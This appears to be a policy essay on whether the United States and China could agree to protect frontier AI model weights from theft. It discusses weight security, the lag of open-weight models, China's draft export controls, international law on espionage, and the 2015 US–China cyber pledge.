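Recruitment might slow even more. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Lohn wants the United States to welcome foreign researchers, and thinks earlier American policies drove some away and helped China recruit them. A strict vetting programme could therefore stop some spies but also drive researchers who know American methods to China.

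Developers could reduce these costs by protecting fewer things. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people have access to the most important secrets at American laboratories, but perhaps only dozens at each laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal those methods in an hour's conversation. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes reserving clearances, classified methods and government-audited data centres for the most dangerous models and leaving low-risk ones unregulated.

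Protecting only selected models would also interfere less with the companies' business. Aschenbrenner wants the data centres that run finished models to be as secure as those that train them, but a completely isolated data centre can't serve customers over the internet. A developer could keep a few models in one for its own research or for government use, but it would have to run its main products elsewhere.

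### How long the locks would take

No developer seems likely to reach this level of security soon. The only specific public estimate places most leading developers close to SL3, two levels below what RAND thinks is needed to withstand a leading state's best effort. Arnold warns that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The report also says that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights, though this is an assessment of capability and opportunity rather than a documented theft.

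A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even if companies made an all-out effort by themselves, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model by making this its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%. Governments have better tools, such as the power to vet staff and to imprison people who leak secrets, but hackers once stole 22 million security-clearance files from the American government.

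Aschenbrenner argues that security only has to stay ahead of the effort China actually makes. In 2024 he thought Beijing had not yet grasped how important AI would become, so companies had time to stop ordinary industrial espionage first and then prepare for more serious attacks. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but he also expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency, and an agency can increase its budget faster than a company can rebuild its data centres.

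During those years, a promise could add to national defences if it reduced the number of attacks. Suppose each serious attempt to steal a model has a 20% chance of success. With five attempts a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With two attempts, it is 36%. A rival might well give up only its clumsiest operations and keep those most likely to work. That would reduce the promise's benefit but wouldn't necessarily eliminate it.

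### When the rival's own weights leak

National defences protect only the weights inside the country, so criminals who can't steal from American developers could still try Chinese ones. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind. If so, criminals who succeeded would get roughly what they could have stolen from an American company six months earlier, and American defences would only have delayed them.

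Supporters of relying on national defences alone have two good replies. Six months can be valuable, because defenders can use the time to repair software that the new models could attack. American security also limits what could leak from China, since a Chinese agency can't leak an American model it never obtained. But neither reply applies to models that China develops itself, and without an agreement Beijing would have no duty even to tell Washington that one had leaked.

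Outsiders may not need to steal a model's weights to get some of its abilities. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original developer's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if their makers publish the models. A criminal group could then download a Chinese model distilled from a well-guarded American one.

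## Whether both governments want frontier weights kept closed

Guarding a frontier model's weights keeps its abilities from criminals and other outsiders only if they can't download a model that is about as good. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, but several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run.

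As a result, the two governments have different stakes in each other's security. A gang that stole a closed American model could attack Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, so Beijing gains from American security. Washington gains nothing from a well-guarded server in Hangzhou if the gang can download the model stored on it. In the earlier example, better security in both countries cut the yearly chance that outsiders would steal a frontier model from 19% to 2%. If developers in either country publish a comparable model, outsiders will have one however much the two governments spend on security.

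### How much time weight security buys

Open-weight models are usually not quite as good as the best closed ones, so a thief still gains something by stealing a closed model. If open-weight models take six months to match a new closed model, a gang that steals the closed one on its release day gets a six-month head start, and a gang that steals it two months later gets four months. Weight security can therefore keep a newly released ability from outsiders only for roughly as long as open models take to catch up, because after that they can download a model that has it.

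Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated the gap from benchmark scores compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in hacking ability alone. Epoch AI also tracks the gap on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

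| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
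| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do in practice. The hacking estimates matter most here, because criminals are most likely to want a model for hacking. The institute found that the gap had narrowed after staying between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of the institute's newer range, so it isn't clear that the gap has kept shrinking.

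Raschka's two figures also show that China could achieve little by closing its models on its own. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, outsiders could still download Ergo, which would leave them about six months behind the frontier instead of three. To keep them further behind, Washington would have to restrain American developers too.

All these estimates compare released models. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, and a thief who took one would gain more. Suppose a company tests a model privately for three months before releasing it, and open models take another six months to match it. Someone who stole the weights at the start of testing would be nine months ahead of everyone who waited for an equivalent open model.

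A delay of a few months is probably valuable in defending against hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. But the repairs have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

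A delay helps less against biological weapons, because no software update protects people from a new virus. If a model could help a terrorist start a pandemic, keeping its weights closed for six months would mostly postpone the danger by six months. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order, or to prepare vaccines, but both take longer than most software repairs. Weight security gives lasting protection against this kind of harm only if developers everywhere also refrain from publishing models that could help cause it.

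Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. Uren infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users, and agrees. That is right about any particular ability, since a model with published weights will eventually have it. It is a less convincing reason to stop guarding the newest models, because defenders benefit from having each new ability first.

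### The argument for publishing

People who favour open weights think closing them does harm. Anyone can adapt an open model to a local language or a specialised job, and run it without sending private data to a foreign company. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions easier collaboration as a benefit. Cheap open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, which matters most to countries without a frontier developer.

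At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into the phrase, since Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable and for better measures against losing control of it. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

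Beijing also has more selfish reasons to allow open releases. According to Webster, the releases showed the world that China was not as far behind as people had thought, spread Chinese technology abroad, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. A company short of chips can't easily serve millions of users while it trains its next model, but it can let users run the current one on their own machines. Open releases therefore partly make up for the American restrictions on chip exports.

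Chinese state media also make an argument about safety. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is Going On with "China's AI Ban"* (2026), from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says American policy rests on the belief that AI is safe only in a few hands. It responds that training a top model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for safety takes far less. If so, many more people could check a model for dangers than could build one.

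Outside testing is valuable, but finding a fault in a published model does not fix the copies people have already downloaded, and a criminal who has one has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Testing would do more good before publication, when a developer can give outside testers access to the closed model.

American companies have also argued for open models. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and most technology companies are poorly defended. He thought closed models would probably leave a few large companies and hostile governments with the best AI, while start-ups and universities went without. Meta was then publishing its own models and stood to gain if others built on them.

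Zuckerberg's argument is fairly strong against attempts to keep weights from a superpower, because most developers are far from SL5. It is much weaker against attempts to keep them from criminals, whom a developer at SL3 should usually be able to stop. A foreign agency that steals a model also has reasons to keep the copy secret, so a theft by a state helps criminals less than a public release does.

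The US government has not consistently favoured closed weights either. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards and so had strategic value. Each government wants the rest of the world to build on its own country's models, and giving the weights away is one of the easiest ways to achieve that.

### The argument that some abilities are too dangerous to publish

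Users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and some models hardly need retraining. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading American models in hacking and biology, and it refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

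A developer can publish a closed model later but can't recall weights once they are published. This favours caution with new abilities, though it doesn't justify keeping every model closed permanently. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in the European Union's AI rules on this point. It argued that models such as DeepSeek-R1 let a wider range of people automate cyberattacks.

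Supporters of open weights can reply that defenders download models too. This is a good reply for hacking, since a hospital's software supplier can search its code for flaws with the same model that attackers use. The reply is poor for biology, because a terrorist needs only one virus to succeed, and giving every laboratory the same model would not protect people from it. The disagreement is therefore partly about which abilities are at issue. Someone could reasonably want developers to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws and withhold one that is good at designing pathogens, but a frontier model may well be good at both.

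### What Beijing has proposed

In July 2026 Beijing seemed to be preparing to restrict its best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Worries about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for controls. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cited policy analysts who thought regulation might soon change.

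The rules that Beijing proposed in October were milder. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sets out the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of them:

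- training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

China's draft export controls would ban some exports altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the banned exports as models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

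The draft would leave open-weight releases almost unrestricted. The list doesn't cover technology that developers have already published. A developer that wanted to publish a new model above the thresholds would need a licence, but would get one automatically, almost as soon as it filed the form, according to *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026). Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft mainly targets private transfers, in which a Chinese company sells a closed model to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad or installs it on a foreign customer's machines.

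Rong's examples are Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which all have more than two trillion parameters. Oddly, the rules would affect ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu already keeps closed, but would hardly affect the published versions of Kimi and Qwen, which a criminal can download.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until a final list takes effect. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) recounts that on 22 October, less than a week after the draft came out, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. Yuyuan Tantian added that both had then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing is closing its most capable models. Still, even an automatic licence requires a developer to tell the ministry before publishing. Officials who later wanted to stop a release could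 end automatic licensing without designing a new system.

The United States once made a similar distinction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before most of it was due to take effect. Officials in both countries have therefore been willing to control the export of a powerful closed model while leaving its developer free to publish a similar one.

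The Chinese draft would ban exports of AI tools for generating malicious code and require a licence for AI technology that helps find software flaws. As one reason for the draft, a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the malicious-code tools could threaten both national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained them. This reason is the most encouraging part of the draft because it is very close to the concern that a common-interest commitment would address.

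Other motives matter too. Rong connects the draft to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. A government worried about losing companies to American buyers would want much the same export rules even if it had no fear of criminals. The announcement also concerns exports, and licensing rules don't stop a gang from breaking into a developer's network, so the tougher penalties for theft discussed in July would have more to do with weight security than the October list does.

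### Which models both governments have reason to lock

Neither government has much reason to spend money guarding weights that anyone can download, or closed weights that a published model matches. Each has strong reasons to guard models built for its armed forces and intelligence services, but it would do that without an agreement, and those are the models its rival's spies most want.

The two governments share an interest in securing general-purpose models that are better at hacking or biology than any that developers have published. Most of these models are currently American. Webster cites a joint American and British assessment that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind. Beijing can therefore let its companies publish their best models at fairly low risk to China, while benefiting from the security of American ones.

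This may not last. If open models lag by six or seven months in hacking, one that matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have been due in October or November. At the same lag, by the middle of 2027 a Chinese developer could have a model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra at breaking into company networks. Publishing its weights would give that ability to anyone who wanted to attack a Chinese bank.

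The draft doesn't settle what would happen then. A strong general-purpose model can write malicious code and find software flaws, yet its developer could apparently publish it under an automatic licence. Beijing would have to decide whether its rules on hacking tools or its support for open releases should prevail. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks could lead Beijing to restrict open models, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. Developers might also close their models for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term prospects of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, and a company that needs revenue may stop giving away its best product.

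Hsiao (2026) writes in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that both governments increasingly treat the most advanced models as strategic assets to control. That is true, but wanting to control models doesn't by itself give two rivals a common interest. When Beijing stops an American company from buying Chinese technology, or Washington tries to keep American weights out of China, each is guarding against the other. Their interests converge only where both fear the same outsiders. The commerce ministry's statement suggests that this overlap is growing, though so far it covers a few abilities and not frontier models in general.

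The list of models worth guarding would also keep changing as open models caught up. In Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), the Chinese ministry's spokesperson promises to remove technologies from its own list when they are no longer advanced. Two governments with a common standard could remove models from theirs in the same way, so that developers had to maintain SL3 or SL4 only while a model was ahead of what anyone could download.

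An agreement that covered only theft would require little of China today, because so many of its best models are open. To protect Americans from Chinese models as well as Chinese from American ones, it would also need a promise not to publish models above an agreed level of danger. Beijing would find that harder to accept than better security, since it would limit a policy that has served Chinese companies well, and American developers of open models would object too. But publication can't be hidden, so this promise would be easier to verify than a promise not to steal, which a government could break without its rival ever finding out.

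## What espionage norms permit and how they apply to weights

A promise not to steal model weights would go well beyond existing international law, which forbids very little peacetime spying. No treaty bans the practice. States punish it under their own criminal laws, so an intelligence officer can commit a crime in another country without the officer's government breaking international law. Those criminal laws work best against people the state can arrest. The United States convicted Linwei Ding, who lived in California, but the five Chinese military officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 with hacking companies such as Westinghouse have never stood trial.

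When one state steals from another, the victim has more legal ways to respond if the theft violated international law. It can then take countermeasures, which are proportionate responses that would otherwise be unlawful. Breaking into the thief's data centre to disable a stolen model might be one. If the theft was lawful, the victim can still expel diplomats, impose sanctions or prosecute the people involved, but it can't take countermeasures.

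### Whether copying a file breaks international law

The most influential study of the question is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding work that legal experts wrote at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the manual's Rule 32 holds that cyber espionage in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, though "the method by which it is carried out might do so". For example, if intruders wrecked a developer's servers while copying its weights, their government might have violated international law. Most of the experts thought that calling an operation espionage doesn't excuse an otherwise illegal act, though a minority thought it sometimes does.

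The main dispute is about sovereignty, a state's exclusive right to exercise government power on its own territory. Most of the manual's experts thought that copying data remotely violates sovereignty only if it has harmful effects in the target country. Weight theft is almost exactly the kind of copying they considered lawful on this point, because the original file stays in place and keeps working.

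The American government takes a similar view. In a 2020 speech that CCDCOE reproduces, the Defense Department's general counsel noted that no treaty bans espionage and that many states practise it. He concluded that customary law, which grows out of what states do because they believe the law requires it, doesn't ban spying either. In 2021 the United States accepted that some remote operations could break international law without amounting to a use of force. It still denied that the law bans all remote operations, especially those with little or no effect.

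Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues the opposite. A state that breaks into a foreign server and copies data exercises its power on another state's territory, even if its hackers never leave home. Terry points out that the target state's own police would often need a court order to get the same data. The ordinary rule on sovereignty has never required damage. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border without permission breaks the law even if it harms nothing, and State Department officials called the Chinese balloon over the United States in early 2023 a violation of sovereignty without claiming it had caused damage. Terry thinks anyone who wants a looser rule for computers has to show that states have accepted one.

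States disagree about whether a hack must cause some threshold of harm before it breaks international law. Terry lists the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and the Czech Republic among the states that want a threshold. France and Iran reject one, as did the African Union in February 2024 on behalf of its 55 members. Terry infers that China and Russia reject it too, because both objected to a clause in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that sometimes lets one state access computer data in another without that state's consent. If Terry is right, China holds a legal view under which much of its own hacking is illegal.

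Other lawyers would allow even more spying than the manual does. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) describes the view of two of them, Corn and Taylor, that sovereignty is only a principle behind other rules. On their view, a state breaks international law when it uses force or coerces another government, and secretly copying a file does neither.

Terry has the stronger argument about the general rule, but the rule gives a developer little protection because most capable states break it and hardly any enforce it. Most governments haven't published a position on international law in cyberspace; Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 that have. Two rivals that wanted to rule out weight theft would therefore have to say so explicitly.

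Terry's approach would also have an odd result for AI companies, because it protects the state where the server is located. If an American developer kept a copy of its weights in a data centre in the Gulf and China stole it, the theft would violate the host country's sovereignty but not that of the United States. An agreement about weights could avoid this by protecting them wherever the developer stores them.

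### Spying for security and spying for profit

The United States defends most spying but says states shouldn't spy to enrich their companies. A January 2014 presidential directive allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States and its partners, not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

This leaves a lot of room for spying on businesses. Under the directive, agencies could still look for breaches of sanctions or for a foreign government's influence over a company. Former CIA director James Woolsey wrote in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies because they won contracts by bribery. The NSA's operation against Huawei was also compatible with the American position, as long as the agency didn't pass what it found to Huawei's competitors.

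Beijing long rejected the distinction. Officially, it opposed all hacking and did none, so it had no acceptable kind to defend. After the American charges of 2014, China's defence ministry accused Washington of hypocrisy, citing the documents Edward Snowden had leaked, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

The two governments also disagreed about what security includes. China's 2015 national security law counts sustainable economic development as part of national security. A government that owns many of its largest companies and fears dependence on foreign technology can see helping a company catch up as defence policy. The American distinction was also convenient for the United States. Its companies led many industries, so it was giving up thefts it mostly didn't need while keeping the political and military spying it was good at.

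China accepted the distinction on paper in its 2015 pledge to the United States, but American policy has since moved towards the older Chinese view. The 2017 US National Security Strategy stated that economic security is national security. Both governments now treat strength in AI as a source of national power, so an official in either could sincerely believe that helping a domestic AI company serves national security.

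### What the G20 and the United Nations have agreed

Less than two months after the American and Chinese presidents made their pledge, the G20 (2015) affirmed that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The statement mentioned trade secrets and other confidential business information, which would include unpublished weights.

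The statement covers only theft that uses information and communications technology (ICT), so it might not apply to a bribed employee who walked out with a hard drive, though it might apply to an employee who uploaded files to a personal account, as Ding did. It also doesn't apply to theft for intelligence or military purposes. It is a political declaration, not a treaty, and it created no procedure for investigating complaints. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network that advises the G20, finds that the commitment has yet to lead to broader action.

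The declaration hasn't become law either. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that customary law doesn't ban economic cyber espionage. Lawyers disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property protect trade secrets from foreign spies, and it is unclear whether a company could sue a state that stole from it. The law firm Mannheimer Swartling, which CCDCOE cites, argues that a state that steals intellectual property is acting much like a business and should lose its usual immunity from foreign courts. That would give an AI developer its own remedy, but a court would still need proof of who took the weights.

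The United Nations has had 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace since 2015. They include cooperating against criminal and terrorist use of computers, encouraging the reporting of software flaws, and not harming the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks. None of the norms is about economic espionage.

The norm on critical infrastructure comes closest to protecting weights. Each state decides which infrastructure is critical, so the United States or China could include its AI data centres. But the norm covers damaging infrastructure or impairing the services it provides, and copying weights does neither.

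UN negotiators reaffirmed the 11 norms in July 2025. In its account of current threats, the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) mentions a need to keep AI systems and their training data secure. It also states that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. A government that considers spying lawful can therefore steal a model and claim to have followed every norm. Digital Watch reported that, during the final negotiations, France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand were among those who wanted to delete passages that emphasised developing new norms.

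The negotiations have since moved to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the body inherited the same 11 norms and the same dispute between states that want to apply the existing norms and states that want binding rules. The Mechanism works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. According to a transcript of the July session in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Pakistan named espionage as one of the ways states use cyber tools, but the targets it wanted off limits were critical infrastructure such as health care, energy and water. Armenia said that states could add voluntary norms over time.

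The new body could at least discuss weights. EU Cyber Direct notes that the previous body had no mandate to address AI, and that the new body's chair also co-chairs a new UN dialogue on AI governance. One of the new body's two working groups will deal with emerging threats and with technology that affects critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Both groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. But delegations asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN work on AI, which would give a reluctant state an easy reason to keep weights off the agenda.

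The UN has gone further against criminals with its Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025. The convention requires members to outlaw breaking into computers and to help one another investigate. China signed at the opening ceremony, but the United States did not. A government can support such a treaty without giving up any spying, so agreement against criminals is easier to reach than agreement about what intelligence services may take.

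### One theft with three purposes

Suppose Chinese intelligence copies the weights of an American model that its developer has withheld from the public because the model is too good at hacking. The legal position would be the same if American intelligence copied the weights of a similar Chinese model.

The service might only want to find out what the model can do, so that it can warn Chinese banks and ministries which of their defences would fail. This is ordinary intelligence work of the kind the United States defends. It would not violate the G20 statement or, on the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, international law. Washington could call it unlawful only by adopting something like Terry's view, which would also make much American spying unlawful.

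The service might instead hand the model to the armed forces, who use it to break into American military networks. The G20 statement still wouldn't apply, because no company gains. The later attacks might well be illegal if they did serious damage, but that wouldn't make the theft illegal. Great powers expect each other to steal weapons secrets, although American officials were furious when they concluded that China had obtained the design of the W-88 warhead.

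If the intelligence service gives the weights to a Chinese developer that sells AI services, the theft looks like the commercial espionage that both governments have renounced. Beijing could still say that the service took the model for security reasons and that the decision to share it came later. The G20 wording concerns the intent behind a theft, so it arguably doesn't cover a later decision to share. If the developer also supplies the armed forces, Beijing could describe the transfer as military procurement.

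The weights of a general-purpose model can be used to find flaws in a bank's software, plan a military operation and answer a paying customer's questions, so a thief who steals them for one purpose can also use them for the others. Most stolen secrets have a more obvious use. A submarine reactor design has little commercial value, and the formula for a white paint pigment has little value to a navy.

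Even a service that wanted only to test the model might end up helping a company. Running a frontier model takes many chips and people who know how to use them, and in both China and the United States most of those people work for AI developers. If the service asked a developer to host the tests, the developer's engineers would see how the model was built and how it behaved, and they would take that knowledge back to their own work.

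The victim, meanwhile, sees only the break-in. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a teaching case for lawyers, begins much as a weight theft would, when a state learns that unknown intruders have been after the trade secrets of several high-tech companies. To prove commercial espionage, investigators would have to identify the intruders and then establish what they wanted, and the evidence of their motive is in the intruders' files.

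Suppose, for illustration, that the victim has a 40% chance of discovering a theft and, if it does, a 50% chance of proving which state was responsible. It could then prove a breach of a simple ban on taking weights in 20% of cases. If it also had to prove a commercial motive, and could do so in one-fifth of those cases, the figure would drop to 4%. In the earlier example of repeated theft, even very patient states needed a detection chance of about 7% to refrain, so only the simple ban would meet that threshold.

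A ban on commercial espionage also has little to do with the danger that both states share. It protects companies from unfair competition, but a model that a spy service stole for purely military reasons can still leak to criminals.

### Three ways to draft a rule

Negotiators could define the forbidden act by the thief's purpose, by the object stolen, or by what the thief does with it afterwards.

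| Rule | What the victim must prove | What spies may still do | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose | The thief meant to help its companies | Steal any model for intelligence or military use | Claiming a security purpose |
| By object | The rival state took protected weights | Read a developer's messages, plans and research | Taking training methods or outputs instead of weights |
| By later use | The thief shared, sold or published its copy | Steal and study any model | Passing on what the model produces instead of the model |

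A rule based on purpose would be the easiest to agree on, because both governments have accepted one before. Negotiators could narrow its main loophole by presuming a commercial motive whenever a company ends up with stolen weights. But the rule would still let an intelligence service steal any weights it kept to itself.

A rule based on what is taken would forbid states from copying certain weights for any reason, so claiming good motives would be no defence. It would still allow the spying that supporters of deterrence by sabotage want to preserve, such as reading a developer's internal messages.

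There is some precedent for protecting particular objects. A UN norm puts the systems of emergency response teams off limits, and in 2017 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that states promise never to tamper with the data and algorithms of financial institutions, though the proposal did not restrict spying. The clearest official definitions of protected weights are the thresholds in the Biden administration's abandoned export rule and in China's draft export rule, but those rules restrict developers from sending their own weights abroad. None of these texts forbids a foreign intelligence service from taking the weights.

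The drafters would have to close several gaps. A thief could compress the weights or train them a little further and claim the result was a different model, so the rule would need to cover altered copies. A fixed threshold of computing power would miss a smaller model that better methods had made just as dangerous. The rule wouldn't cover distillation or the theft of training methods, which some Americans fear more than the theft of weights. Neither government is likely to promise to leave alone models the other has built for its armed forces. If the text exempted those models, each side would be tempted to claim that any model the rival's army used was a military one.

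Even a clear rule may not change what spies do. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects an embassy's archives and documents at any time and wherever they are, whatever the intruder's purpose, but governments have kept spying on embassies. They share an interest in the convention as a whole, since every state has diplomats abroad to protect, but they have still broken this part of it when they expected to get away with it.

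A rule about how states use stolen weights would suit people who want to guard against criminals but tolerate state spying. It would let an intelligence service steal a model but require it to keep the copy in one well-guarded place, and forbid it to share the weights with companies or publish them. These limits address the risk of leaks, which grows with every company that receives a copy.

Such a rule would be hard to police, because a state couldn't show that it was guarding a stolen model properly without admitting that it had one. An intelligence service could also use the model to write millions of worked answers for a domestic developer to train on. The developer would get much of the benefit without having the weights, and might not know where the data came from. Some breaches would still be discovered. For example, if a company published a model built on stolen weights, the original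 developer could compare the two sets of weights.

The best draft would probably ban both taking weights and accepting, using or passing on weights that someone else has stolen. The second ban would cover a company that received a model from its own country's spies and a government that bought one from a criminal gang. Both rivals have good reason to want such purchases banned, because a gang that can't run a frontier model itself has much more reason to steal one if a government will pay for it.

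## What the 2015 US–China cyber agreement achieved

In Washington on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. By then, security firms were already detecting far fewer Chinese intrusions than two years earlier, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Supporters of a similar pledge on model weights can cite the decline, and opponents can cite the accusations, so it matters how much the 2015 pledge affected Chinese hacking.

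### How the agreement came about

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). That year an American commission estimated that intellectual property theft cost the United States more than $300 billion a year, and blamed China for 50% to 80% of it. Segal and Laskai cite the estimate in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief, but warn that the damage is hard to measure. Obama raised the subject with Xi in June 2013, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying weakened Washington's position.

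The Obama administration then turned to punishment. In May 2014 it charged five PLA officers with spying on six American organisations in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone responsible for large-scale theft of trade secrets by hacking. That summer, shortly before Xi's state visit, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals.

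Nine days before the announcement, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. According to press reports, it also arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's request. Sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, and China avoided them by making the promise. By mid-October the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the order.

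Critics thought China had been treated too leniently. In eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes*, one of them, Healey, said that China had never faced consequences for espionage, and warned that after years without progress Americans would overrate a small success. China had indeed faced few consequences so far, but Beijing probably would not have sent Meng unless it expected them to become more serious.

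### What the presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help concerning malicious cyber activity, and to discuss norms in a group of senior experts. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side had answered these requests, and China's Ministry of State Security was among the agencies due to attend. Either side could escalate a complaint through a hotline.

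USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation* quotes a parallel statement on trade, which affirmed that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property to help their companies. This wording also covers theft by bribed employees, while the better-known sentence covers only hacking. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the statement drew much less attention.

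The agreement had no definitions, verification or penalties. Two months later, Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement*, asked whether it protected information such as a power grid's operating data or left it open to spying. The text doesn't specify. The only apparent penalty came from Obama's separate sanctions order, which the United States could use or drop as it chose.

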